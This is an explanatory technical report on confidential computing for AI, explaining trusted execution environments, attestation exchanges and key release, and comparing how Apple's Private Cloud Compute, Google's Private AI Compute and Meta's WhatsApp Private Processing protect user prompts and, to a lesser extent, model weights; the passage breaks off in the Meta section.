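# Confidential computing for user prompts and for model weights

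## What confidential computing protects, and from whom

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The processor isolates the memory a program runs in from the rest of the machine. It also signs evidence of which program is running there, so that someone connecting remotely can check the program before sending it anything secret. In AI, the secrets are prompts and model weights. "Prompt" here covers both what a user sends to a model and the model's reply. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model.

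Apple and several cloud companies already use confidential computing to hide prompts from the company that runs the service. Hiding weights from the owner of the machines, or from the staff of the company that trained the model, requires much of the same hardware, but the adversary and the party that has to check the evidence are different.

### Prompts and weights in the clear

Encryption has long protected data in storage and data crossing a network, but data is harder to encrypt while it is in use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes inference (running a trained model to get an answer) as a long series of mathematical operations, including matrix multiplications, on the input and the model's weights, which number from hundreds of billions to a few trillion in the largest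 models. The chip needs both the input and the weights in unencrypted form, and the output it produces is also unencrypted.

Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it could not yet work at the scale and speed inference requires. A typical scheme also gives no assurance that the server performed the right operations on the data.

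At some point a chip holds the prompt and the weights unencrypted, and on an ordinary server many parties could read them there. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read each virtual machine's memory. So can anyone who administers the hypervisor or breaks into it. Confidential computing leaves the data unencrypted inside the chip but reduces the number of parties who can reach it. The slowdown can be small. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, claims up to 98 percent of the inference performance of an unprotected system.

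### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The walled-off region is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The standard definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software companies. Under this definition, a TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter the code. Unauthorized parties include other applications, the machine's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access.

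The consortium insists on hardware because an attacker who controls a lower layer of a computer can usually get around the defences of the layers above it. The most common form of TEE today is an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds.

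Isolation alone gives a remote customer little assurance. Mike Bursell explains in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that a customer who wants a TEE because they distrust the machine's owner cannot rely on the owner's word that the program is running in one. The customer needs evidence that the owner could not have forged. That evidence starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, which changes if the software changes. Attestation is a statement, signed with a hardware key, that reports the measurement and the configuration to a remote party. By the consortium's definition, a protected virtual machine without attestation is not confidential computing.

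Deployments vary considerably in how much a measurement covers. In many, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the hash covers the virtual machine's image but not the applications that run on it afterwards. Machines with identical measurements may therefore be doing different work, and an administrator who can log in can change a machine after launch without changing its hash. A stricter arrangement also measures the application and removes interactive logins, so that nobody can easily alter the machine once the application has loaded.

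The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a confidential virtual machine, this includes a whole guest operating system, which is a lot of code to trust.

### The exchange that releases a secret

Attestation becomes useful when access to a secret depends on it. Details vary by product, but the exchange between a TEE and a verifier, the party that has to be convinced, usually runs as follows.

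1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the TEE.
2. The TEE generates a temporary key pair. The private key stays in its isolated memory.
3. The hardware signs the public key and the nonce together with the TEE's measurement and configuration. It uses an attestation key whose certificate traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the values it is willing to accept, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
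5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the secret to the temporary public key and sends it. The machine's owner carries the message but cannot open it.

Let *m* be the measurement, *c* the configuration, *n* the nonce and *pk* the temporary public key. The evidence is Sign(*m*, *c*, *n*, *pk*), and the answer is Enc(*pk*, *s*), where *s* is the secret. Each signed value prevents a specific attack. Without *m*, a program written to steal the secret would pass verification. Without *c*, a TEE in debug mode would pass, and the host could inspect its contents. Without *n*, the host could replay evidence recorded before it tampered with the machine. Without *pk*, the host could forward genuine evidence, substitute its own public key, and decrypt the answer.

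*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides verification between one role that appraises the evidence and another, the relying party, that acts on the result. A single machine can do both, but the relying party often leaves the appraisal to an outside attestation service, which it then has to trust as well. If the owner of the machines runs that service, the customer still has to trust the owner.

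The whole exchange also hangs on the attestation key. An attacker who extracts one can sign evidence for a TEE that does not exist.

### One exchange, two uses

For prompts, the verifier is the user's device and the secret is the prompt. The device checks the evidence, encrypts the prompt to the TEE's temporary key, and sends it through any servers in between. This protects the prompt from the company running the service only if decryption happens inside the TEE. If the encrypted connection ends at an ordinary front-end server, the company can read the prompt there before it reaches the TEE.

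The user's device also needs a way to determine which measurements to accept. Nobody can work out from a hash alone what the software does with a prompt, so someone has to publish the software or at least let outsiders examine it. One tool for this is a transparency log, a public append-only record of software releases that a device can use to check what a server runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the user's check as optional. They write that without it, the system may still process the data confidentially, but the user must explicitly trust the model's owner.

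For weights, the verifier is a key server, which holds a decryption key and releases it only to a TEE whose attestation it accepts. The encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage. When a new TEE starts, it fetches them, completes the attestation exchange with the key server, receives the key and decrypts the weights in its own memory. Birkholz and colleagues include this among their reference cases. Their example is a manufacturer that puts a machine-learning model on devices it sells and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, potentially including the customer. Their next case, which they describe as a generalization of this one, covers any confidential data, such as health or payroll records.

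Confidential computing works in almost the same way for user prompts and model weights, but the two uses differ in who decides which measurements are acceptable. When users' devices verify, that decision is spread over many machines that the service does not own. A key server has one list, and anyone who can edit it can add a program that copies the weights out. This is a serious problem if the adversary works for the company that keeps the list, but not if the adversary is the owner of the hardware.

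### Assets, adversaries and verifiers

It helps to distinguish four parties: the user, who sends prompts; the developer, who trained the model and owns its weights; the operator, who runs the inference service; and the host, who controls the physical machines and the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* uses three (model owner, data owner and infrastructure provider), as do Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but using three tends to obscure the operator, which is often the most important adversary for prompts.

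One company may fill several of these roles. A developer that serves its own model from rented cloud machines is also the operator, and the cloud provider is the host. A cloud provider that sells access to other companies' models, as Amazon does with its Bedrock service, is both operator and host. A hospital that runs a proprietary model on its own servers is user, operator and host, and the developer is the only outsider. A developer with its own data centres is also operator and host, so guarding its weights against the host would mean guarding them against some of its own people. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, or whose account an attacker has taken over.

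| Asset | Adversary | Verifier | What the verifier sends to the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The operator | The user's device | The prompt |
| Prompts | The host | The user's device, or the operator on its users' behalf | The prompt, or a key that protects it |
| Weights | The host | The developer's key server | The key that decrypts the weights |
| Weights | The developer's insiders | A key server whose rules no insider can change alone | The key that decrypts the weights |

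The two rows for prompts require rather different checks. When prompts are protected from the host, the user and the operator have the same interest, and an operator that wants to keep its cloud provider out can check the evidence for everyone. When prompts are protected from the operator, the user has to check software that the operator itself usually wrote. Checking the signature is easy compared with establishing that the measured program does not log prompts or pass them on.

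For weights, the third row is the standard use of the technology, and the developer has a strong incentive to configure its key server properly. The fourth row is harder because the insiders may run the key server, write the software whose measurement it accepts, or have handled the weights before they were encrypted. The Confidential Computing Consortium claimed in 2026 guidance that measuring the application and removing logins makes the attack surface much smaller, even for an organization's own system administrators. These measures help more against people who operate the servers than against people who approve the code.

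Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of the most dangerous models may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the owners cannot access them directly. They link this suggestion to SL4 and SL5, the top two of five security levels for weights defined by RAND, an American research organization. Both levels are meant to protect against state-backed attackers, with SL5 covering the more capable ones.

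### How a GPU joins the TEE

TDX and SEV-SNP protect memory attached to the CPU, but large models run on GPUs or other accelerators, which have their own memory. There are two ways to bring an accelerator inside the boundary.

The first is native support, where the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In principle, it could then receive prompts and weights encrypted end to end, and the rest of the machine would forward data it could not read. NVIDIA's GPUs, from the Hopper generation on, instead work together with the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, states that their confidential mode cannot operate without a TEE on the processor side.

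*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a confidential virtual machine sends data to a GPU. The GPU boots in its confidential mode. The driver inside the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU's firmware, and they establish a shared encryption key. The GPU must then pass attestation before any program may run on it. The virtual machine then encrypts data in its private memory and places the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", which is ordinary memory that the host can access. The GPU copies the data in and decrypts it. Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer if both the processor and the GPU support this.

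A large model needs several GPUs, so the links between them must be protected too. Hopper GPUs in eight-GPU mode send data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. The later Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, and NVIDIA describes its Rubin platform as the first TEE to span a whole rack. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a Blackwell setup with a virtual machine under Intel TDX, where prompts, generated tokens, the model's intermediate values and its weights are all protected in the same way on the processor, on the links and in GPU memory. A remote verifier checks evidence from Intel's hardware together with evidence from the GPU.

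The second way is to attach an accelerator that lacks such features, or does not use them, to a TEE on the processor. The hardware or the hypervisor can restrict access to the accelerator to the TEE, or the designer can treat the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this leaves an opening for some attacks because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator also still needs some other means of protecting its memory and disabling debugging. Treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE also adds the operating system and its services to the trusted computing base.

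### What the technology does not promise

Availability is the most obvious thing that confidential computing does not protect, since the host can cut the power or the network at any time. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares the threat models of four commercial designs, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and all four exclude denial of service against the guest.

Confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the guest operating system or the application, as the Confidential Computing Consortium states. A measurement mostly describes the state of the TEE at launch, so an attacker who exploits a bug later leaves the attestation unchanged. Once the bug is known, verifiers can refuse the vulnerable version, which protects later users but not those whose data was already exposed. A program designed to leak data also passes attestation if its measurement is on the verifier's list. Data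 outside the TEE needs its own protection, because an insecure backup can expose the weights however well the inference servers are built.

Confidential computing aims to stop only some physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes simple attacks in its scope, such as reading memory chips after chilling them or plugging a malicious device into a port. Individual products fall short of this; in Bertani's comparison, AMD's design does not cover the chilled-memory attack. Long, invasive attacks on the chip itself and tampering at the factory are out of scope.

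In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers a secret from the timing or power use of a computation. The consortium assumes in its guarantee that no exploitable side channels exist, though it acknowledges in the same document that researchers have demonstrated them against certain TEEs. It holds chip makers, other vendors and application developers jointly responsible for preventing them.

Outsiders have trouble judging how well the hardware meets even its stated goals. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says that NVIDIA discloses too little about its GPU design for a proper evaluation. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, finds that confidential computing is not enough on its own to secure an entire system and advises users to remain cautious.

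The consortium aims only to make reading a TEE's contents no longer an "economically or logically viable attack" for whoever owns or controls the machine. It adds that some attackers, including nation states, weigh the costs differently. That exception may not matter much for most prompts, but it is hard to set aside for the weights of a frontier model, because the threat models for SL4 and SL5 include such attackers.

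## Apple Private Cloud Compute: keeping prompts from Apple and its hosts

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server side of Apple Intelligence, the AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers. It handles requests that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple developed the original models, wrote the server software and designed the chips, so Apple is the party best placed to read a user's prompt. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promised that nobody except the user would have access to the data, and explicitly said that this ruled out access by its own staff with administrative access to the servers.

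Apple turned that promise into five requirements: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

### One request, out and back

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and traced a request like summarizing a long note in the Notes app. A background program on the device determines whether a local model can handle the request. In their tests on macOS, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, while summaries, tables and suggested email replies went to PCC. The device does not indicate to the user where a request will run, and no setting restricts requests to local models.

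Before sending a cloud request, a device needs permission that does not identify its user. The device authenticates to Apple's Identity Service, which checks that the device is eligible and signs a long-lived token called a token-granting token. Apple uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the token without seeing it. In simplified form, the device picks a token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends *t*·*r*ᵉ mod *N*, where *N* and *e* make up Apple's public key. Apple raises this to its private exponent *d* and returns *t*ᵈ·*r* mod *N*, because *r*ᵉᵈ = *r*. The device divides by *r* to get *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on *t*. Apple can later verify the signature but cannot tell which device the token came from. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) compares the token to an arcade coin, which works in a machine without revealing who bought it.

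The device then presents the token to a second service, which checks that the token is valid, that Apple has not blocked it and that the device has not exceeded a rate limit. The service then issues the device a batch of one-time tokens, again using blind signatures. The device can skip both steps until these tokens run out.

Next, a load balancer offers the device a small group of servers (Apple calls them nodes) that are likely to be free. The device checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation, whose measurements must match a software release in a public transparency log. The device then encrypts the prompt and the name of the desired model with a key, and encrypts that key to the public keys of only the nodes that pass both checks.

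The device sends the encrypted request through a relay run by an outside company, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare. The relay receives the device's IP address but cannot read the request. Apple's gateway receives the request without the address and checks the attached one-time token. The gateway cannot read the prompt either, because only the chosen nodes hold the private keys. One of those nodes decrypts the request, checks the token-granting token inside, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

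Dittmar and colleagues tested how strictly Apple's servers enforce the token checks by altering the tokens on their own devices. The servers rejected expired one-time tokens but accepted a single token between two and five times. They accepted tokens from another Mac, although Apple documents a check that each one-time token derives from the token-granting token sent with it. They also accepted a token-granting token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

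None of this exposes a prompt. The tokens mainly protect Apple from unauthorized use of its servers, and a request still needs a valid one-time token. But the live servers skipped the signature check even though it is in Apple's published source code, so reading the source is not enough to establish what a server does.

Another finding, more relevant to privacy, is that each one-time token contains the value SHA-256(*T* ‖ *s*), a hash of the token-granting token *T* joined to a random value *s*. Anyone who holds the hash, *T* and *s* can work out which requests came from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request. A compromised node could therefore link some of a device's requests to each other, but not to a name.

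### Inside the node

Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a prompt after decrypting it, so Apple has to build deletion into the node's own software and hardware.

Under the first requirement, stateless computation, a node may use a prompt only to fulfil the user's request and may keep nothing afterwards, even for logging or debugging. The inference software deletes the data when it finishes. The node also periodically recycles the memory spaces that handled prompts, in case some data remained there by mistake. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, protects anything written to disk. It generates a new random encryption key for the data volume at every restart and never stores the key, so nobody can read the volume's old contents afterwards.

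The Security Guide, Apple's technical manual for PCC, now describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that holds longer conversations and uses tools. According to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, the agent uses a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state". A conversation needs some memory of its earlier turns, but this design is less strictly stateless than the 2024 announcement suggested.

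Apple's second requirement is that its guarantees be technically enforceable. It gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic and ends up logging thousands of requests during troubleshooting. A policy against logging would not reliably prevent this, so Apple keeps such machines outside the trust boundary and gives them no decryption keys. A node can run only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The enclave also holds the keys that decrypt requests and prevents anyone from copying them out.

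These rules exclude just-in-time compilation, which generates new machine code as a program runs. In *PCC* (2024), a review written from Apple's text alone in the week of the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits called the design excellent. The firm noted that this choice is unusual because AI software widely uses just-in-time compilation for speed, even though the technique has been a steady source of security holes. The firm was less confident about the GPU. Apple probably writes its GPU code in a language that does not enforce memory safety, and some Apple GPUs were still vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that lets one program read another's model output on the same machine. Trail of Bits expected PCC's hardware to have leaks of this kind, but thought Apple's non-targetability measures would make them harder to use against a chosen person.

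The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, concerns Apple's own engineers. Companies usually let administrators log in to a server during an outage, and whoever logs in can copy what is there. PCC nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only metrics and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node. Trail of Bits observed that outsiders could not judge this safeguard without knowing which fields the logs contain. Apple partly addressed this in October 2024, when it published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* and released source code for several components, including the program that filters the logs.

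All these restrictions depend on nobody tampering with the node before it locks down. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes a flaw in the first program that runs when a node starts. This program has full privileges, and it downloads and unpacks the node's software before the services that enforce the restrictions are running. An attacker who supplied a malicious configuration could write files almost anywhere on the node. The researcher who found the flaw used it to redirect the node's telemetry to a server he controlled. A validation function that could have stopped him was empty in Apple's published source code.

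*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies the researcher as Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder. The payment is the most Apple offered in 2024 for exposing user data from a privileged network position. Selmanaj found the flaw in a simulated node that Apple provides for research, so he did not show that anyone had used it against live servers. An attacker would also need control over a node's configuration, which suggests someone working inside Apple's operations or someone who has broken into them, but those are the people PCC is meant to exclude. The faulty program was genuine Apple software, so its presence alone would not have caused a node to fail attestation.

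### Spreading requests across the fleet

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a node might defeat some of its hardware protection and extract the data it is processing. The fourth requirement, non-targetability, is therefore that no attacker should be able to target a particular user's prompts without compromising the system so broadly that Apple would probably notice.

Apple protects prompts partly by making its servers harder to tamper with. It photographs each server's components at high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Staff check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. The server gets its certificate only after these checks, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without one.

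Apple commissions an independent audit of this procedure. Ernst & Young (2026) concluded that Apple's controls over it were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. People from three separate Apple teams must be present when certificates are issued, and each node must pass five checks. According to the audit, some nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which provide physical security there. Ernst & Young did not test those companies' controls. Its opinion covers how Apple sets up nodes and gives no assurance about the integrity of the AI service itself, and the firm says the report is not for the general public to rely on.

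The other part, which Apple calls target diffusion, is meant to stop an attacker who has compromised one node from steering a chosen person's requests to it. The load balancer is the obvious place to attempt such steering, so Apple withholds from it anything that identifies the user. The relay hides the user's IP address, the blind-signed token carries no identity, and the unencrypted part of the request contains little more than what the system needs to find the right model.

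Encrypting each request to only a few nodes limits the damage further. If each request is encrypted to *k* of a fleet's *N* nodes, and the load balancer spreads requests evenly, one compromised node can decrypt a share *k*/*N* of the traffic. For a user who sends *q* requests, the chance that the node can decrypt at least one is 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*q*. With a hypothetical *k*/*N* of one in a thousand, that chance would be about 63 percent for a user who sent a thousand requests. Target diffusion therefore cannot guarantee that an attacker never sees a given person's prompt, but it prevents the attacker from choosing whose prompts to see. The attacker learns who wrote a prompt only if the text reveals it.

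Trail of Bits raised that last problem in its review, noting that Apple can strip identifying details from the metadata but has practically no way to strip them from the prompt. Dittmar and colleagues note that the scheme also assumes Apple and the relay company do not share internet addresses. Apple says outsiders can statistically audit the load balancer's choices to catch an attacker who controls both the load balancer and a node. Trail of Bits doubted this, because an attacker with that much control could probably fake the statistics unless the auditors measured traffic on the network itself.

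### The transparency log and the published software

The fifth requirement, verifiable transparency, lets outsiders check whether the software on the nodes behaves as promised. The transparency log contains the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, and Apple cannot remove a release from it without detection. Apple could still sign a release that copies prompts, but it would have to permanently record that release in a log that researchers inspect.

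Apple also committed to publishing the software images behind the log entries, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. It gives itself until 90 days after a release enters the log or until the related software update is available, whichever comes first. Since devices check for the log entry, a release can apparently handle prompts for some weeks before outsiders can examine it.

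Researchers can study the images in the Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools that runs node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. They can use it to check the log's consistency, download and boot any release, and modify the software to test how it behaves. Apple has published source code for selected security-critical parts and offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges. Selmanaj's discovery is good evidence that this openness works, at least when a skilled researcher makes the effort.

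Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which would let an outsider compile the source code and obtain exactly the published binary. Dittmar and colleagues add that the binaries contain no symbols, the names that help a reader navigate a compiled program. A thorough review therefore requires reverse engineering, which few people have the skill or time to do.

Trail of Bits also objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Mortensen specifies that users must still trust Apple's supply chain and the way it creates the nodes' keys. If Apple generated those keys badly, or gave many machines the same one, the signatures would still verify but would prove very little. He presents this as a hypothetical, and nobody has reported it happening. Apple also writes the software that verifies attestations on the user's device, so it decides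 what the device accepts.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on machines it neither built nor owned. Apple's next generation of models draws on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and Apple chose Google Cloud for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) keeps the five requirements for PCC unchanged and describes new ways to meet them.

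On servers without its own chips, Apple has to build the isolation from other companies' parts. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the arrangement. Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs provide the isolation, and Titan, a security chip designed by Google, helps ensure the integrity of the physical machine and its boot process.

Apple counts everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of its trusted computing base, and it applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to all of it. A typical customer of confidential computing treats the host as hostile and does not ask what software it runs. Apple says it includes the host because it does not want to rely on confidential computing alone against attackers with privileged access to the host, particularly for side-channel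 attacks. To make this possible, Google and Apple built an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect. This approach enlarges the trusted computing base and gives reviewers more code to read, but it provides a second line of defence if the hardware isolation fails.

The hardware ledger partly makes up for Apple having less control over Google's servers than over its own. Apple cannot photograph and seal every machine as Google's suppliers build it, so it keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable record of all Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. If someone added a tampered server to the fleet, it should have no legitimate entry. InfoQ (2026) interprets this as Apple tracking every physical component without relying on Google's attestation, and claims that no other cloud customer does the same. In its own, much shorter description, Apple does not say who writes the entries,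 how entries are matched to physical machines, or whether outsiders can read the ledger.

Apple also changed how a node proves what it is running. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases the software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ names Intel, NVIDIA and Google as the vendors and concludes that compromising one of them would not break the chain. This seems right about forgery, provided that both pieces of evidence can be shown to come from the same machine. Two valid signatures do not protect against a flaw in the software they describe, as the Selmanaj case illustrates.

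The third addition protects the private keys that decrypt requests. On Apple silicon, the Secure Enclave holds these keys. Google's machines have no Secure Enclave, so Apple puts the keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no external input. The software that reads requests is the most likely to be compromised, because a request might contain an attack. An attacker who took over that software could presumably read the prompts passing through it, but could not steal the keys to decrypt other traffic or impersonate the node. Apple reduces the exposure further by reading incoming network data in a dedicated process and by frequently restarting the shared inference software.

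Google does not get to choose the software. Apple's devices accept only PCC releases that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever the machine stands.

### How much had arrived by October 2026

Much of this was still planned when Apple announced it. In June, Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview period. Early users may have sent prompts to nodes that lacked some of the protections, and Apple did not specify which ones came first. It promised to publish all binaries, provide research tools and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. It also planned to share more technical detail at a conference later that month and release an updated Security Guide later in the year.

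In June, NVIDIA described its GPUs as already running confidential inference for PCC. Apple does not appear to have announced since then that the ramp is complete or that the Google Cloud binaries are available. The Security Guide contents list that ConductAtlas had captured by August 2026 includes chapters on agents, speech and image generation, but none named for Google Cloud, NVIDIA, TDX or the hardware ledger, though other chapters may cover those subjects.

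Most of the independent evidence is about the older system. Ernst & Young's audit period ended in April 2026, before the announcement, and its system description mentions only Apple silicon. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in March. Trail of Bits reviewed the 2024 design, although its complaint that Apple owns the attestation keys applies less to a system that needs evidence from two other vendors.

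*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer's post on Apple's developer site, asks whether the original guarantees hold on every vendor's hardware and how users can find out where a given request was processed. Apple's announcement answers the first question in principle, since the requirements are the same everywhere, but it offers users no way to tell Google's machines from Apple's. Devices keep an Apple Intelligence Report with transparency data about PCC, which would be a natural place for that information.

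### What Apple says about its own weights

Apple's guarantees are about user data. Apple did not promise to keep the models' weights secret in either its 2024 or its 2026 announcement. The confidentiality commitment in Ernst & Young's report also covers prompts and the context sent with them.

When PCC ran on Apple silicon, Apple owned both the models and the servers, so it had no cloud provider to hide the weights from. The only protection it mentions for the weights is against tampering. Code and "model assets" get the same protection as the Signed System Volume, which Apple's operating systems use to detect changes to their own files. This should stop a node from running an altered model, but it does not stop anyone from reading or copying the model.

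Apple has explained only part of how weights reach a node. Nodes download their software at startup in signed bundles called cryptexes, which can contain data as well as code, and the Security Guide has a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets". Apple probably delivers weights in one of these two ways. Sentry's analysis shows that the startup program can unpack Apple's encrypted archive format, so Apple could encrypt the weights for delivery. Apple did not say in its announcements whether it does, who would hold the key, or whether a node must pass attestation to get it. Without knowing whether attestation is required, nobody outside Apple can tell whether PCC has anything like the key server needed to protect weights from a host.

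Apple does not publish the production weights for inspection. Its promise to release software images refers to executables, and the Virtual Research Environment runs "demonstration models". Dittmar and colleagues confirm that the models behind PCC are not openly accessible, presumably because publishing the weights for researchers to check would also give them to everyone else.

As a result, outsiders can examine the code that handles a prompt but can study the model only by querying it. Dittmar and colleagues found that it scored below Apple's published results on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, using Apple's 2024 prompting method. One of several possible explanations they list is that the model differs from the one Apple tested, but they think differences in configuration and setup are more likely. Being unable to inspect the model hardly affects privacy for a simple summary, because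 the node's code determines where the output goes. It may matter more when the model acts as an agent, because its output can then influence which tools receive the user's data.

Apple may have less reason than usual to hide model weights from the host when the host is Google Cloud. NVIDIA describes the new models as custom-built by Apple and Google together, so Google presumably knows a good deal about them already. TDX and the Blackwell GPUs still encrypt the weights in memory along with the prompts, but Apple does not present this as a benefit in its announcement. Apple's rule about two independent vendors applies only to components that could leak user data, so it would not cover a storage server that holds the weights but never handles prompts.

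## Confidential AI services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, have each built a service intended to give prompts much the same privacy as Apple's Private Cloud Compute. In all four, the user's device encrypts the prompt for software running in isolated hardware, and the servers in between forward it without being able to read it. The services differ less in this design than in who checks the attestation and how much of the software outsiders can examine.

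### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models for features that need more computing power than a phone has. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), nobody except the user, not even Google, can access the data it processes. Administrators get no access to user data even in an emergency.

The servers that receive and route requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs. Google describes the TPU servers as a "hardened TPU platform" rather than a TEE. It says that their privacy and security are comparable to a typical TEE's, that they run only attested software, and that nobody can open a command shell on them.

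In 2025 Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explain how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone's software contains a public key. The matching private key stays in Keystore, an internal Google service that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other systems.
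2. A front-end server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, which manages all computing jobs on Google's network. Borg Prime checks the evidence and issues the server a signed token that expires after a while.
3. The server presents the token to Keystore, which then performs the decryption the server needs to read the phone's data.

The phone therefore relies on Borg Prime to appraise the hardware evidence. Google's servers rely on it too when they verify each other.

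Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against malicious insiders, but not against Google "as a whole organization". If Google decided to read prompts, Borg Prime could issue a token to a modified front-end server that sent copies elsewhere. The reviewers consider some such power unavoidable, because Google also builds the TPUs and could add a hidden channel to them. That is true of the chips, but it does not explain why outsiders should be unable to check the software. Apple also designs its own chips, yet its devices check every software release against a public log.

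Google's transparency measures were only partly in place at launch. It publishes hashes of the servers' application binaries before they handle any traffic, and the library that sets up encrypted sessions is open source. But an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to establish whether the system had been compromised. Anderson and colleagues write that, in effect, only Google and the auditors it admits could do this. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of its code and binaries available for inspection.

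The review produced eleven findings, three of medium risk and none higher. One of the three concerned timing. A phone contacts one server to get an anonymous token and another to send its request, so someone who can see both could match the times and identify the user, especially when few people are using the service. Google uses relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly to hide the phone's internet address, but they do not hide the timing. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. The reviewers did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps, so the review provides little evidence about the isolation on which the rest of the design depends.

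Google does not mention protecting Gemini's weights in its white paper, although the weights are proprietary. Google hosts Gemini itself, so the relevant adversaries are its own insiders. Blocking shell access to running servers presumably also makes it harder to copy the weights from them.

The administrative rules that NCC Group reviewed protect prompts but may not protect weights. While a server is loading, it runs in a mode with looser rules so that staff can repair it. Google says in its documentation that entering this mode requires a fresh installation and that nobody can use it to reach data while the service is running. This is enough to protect prompts, which arrive only after the stricter rules take effect. But weights have to be on the server before the first prompt arrives, and neither Google nor its reviewers discuss which rules apply when the weights are loaded.

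### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot read them and normally could not run an AI model on them. Meta's Private Processing service lets users ask for a summary of unread messages or help with writing. Meta promises in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper it has since revised, that using the service does not make messages available to "Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else."

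The latest version describes an exception for questions that need current information. The model can write a web search query, which leaves the TEE in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. A short query can still reveal something about a private conversation.

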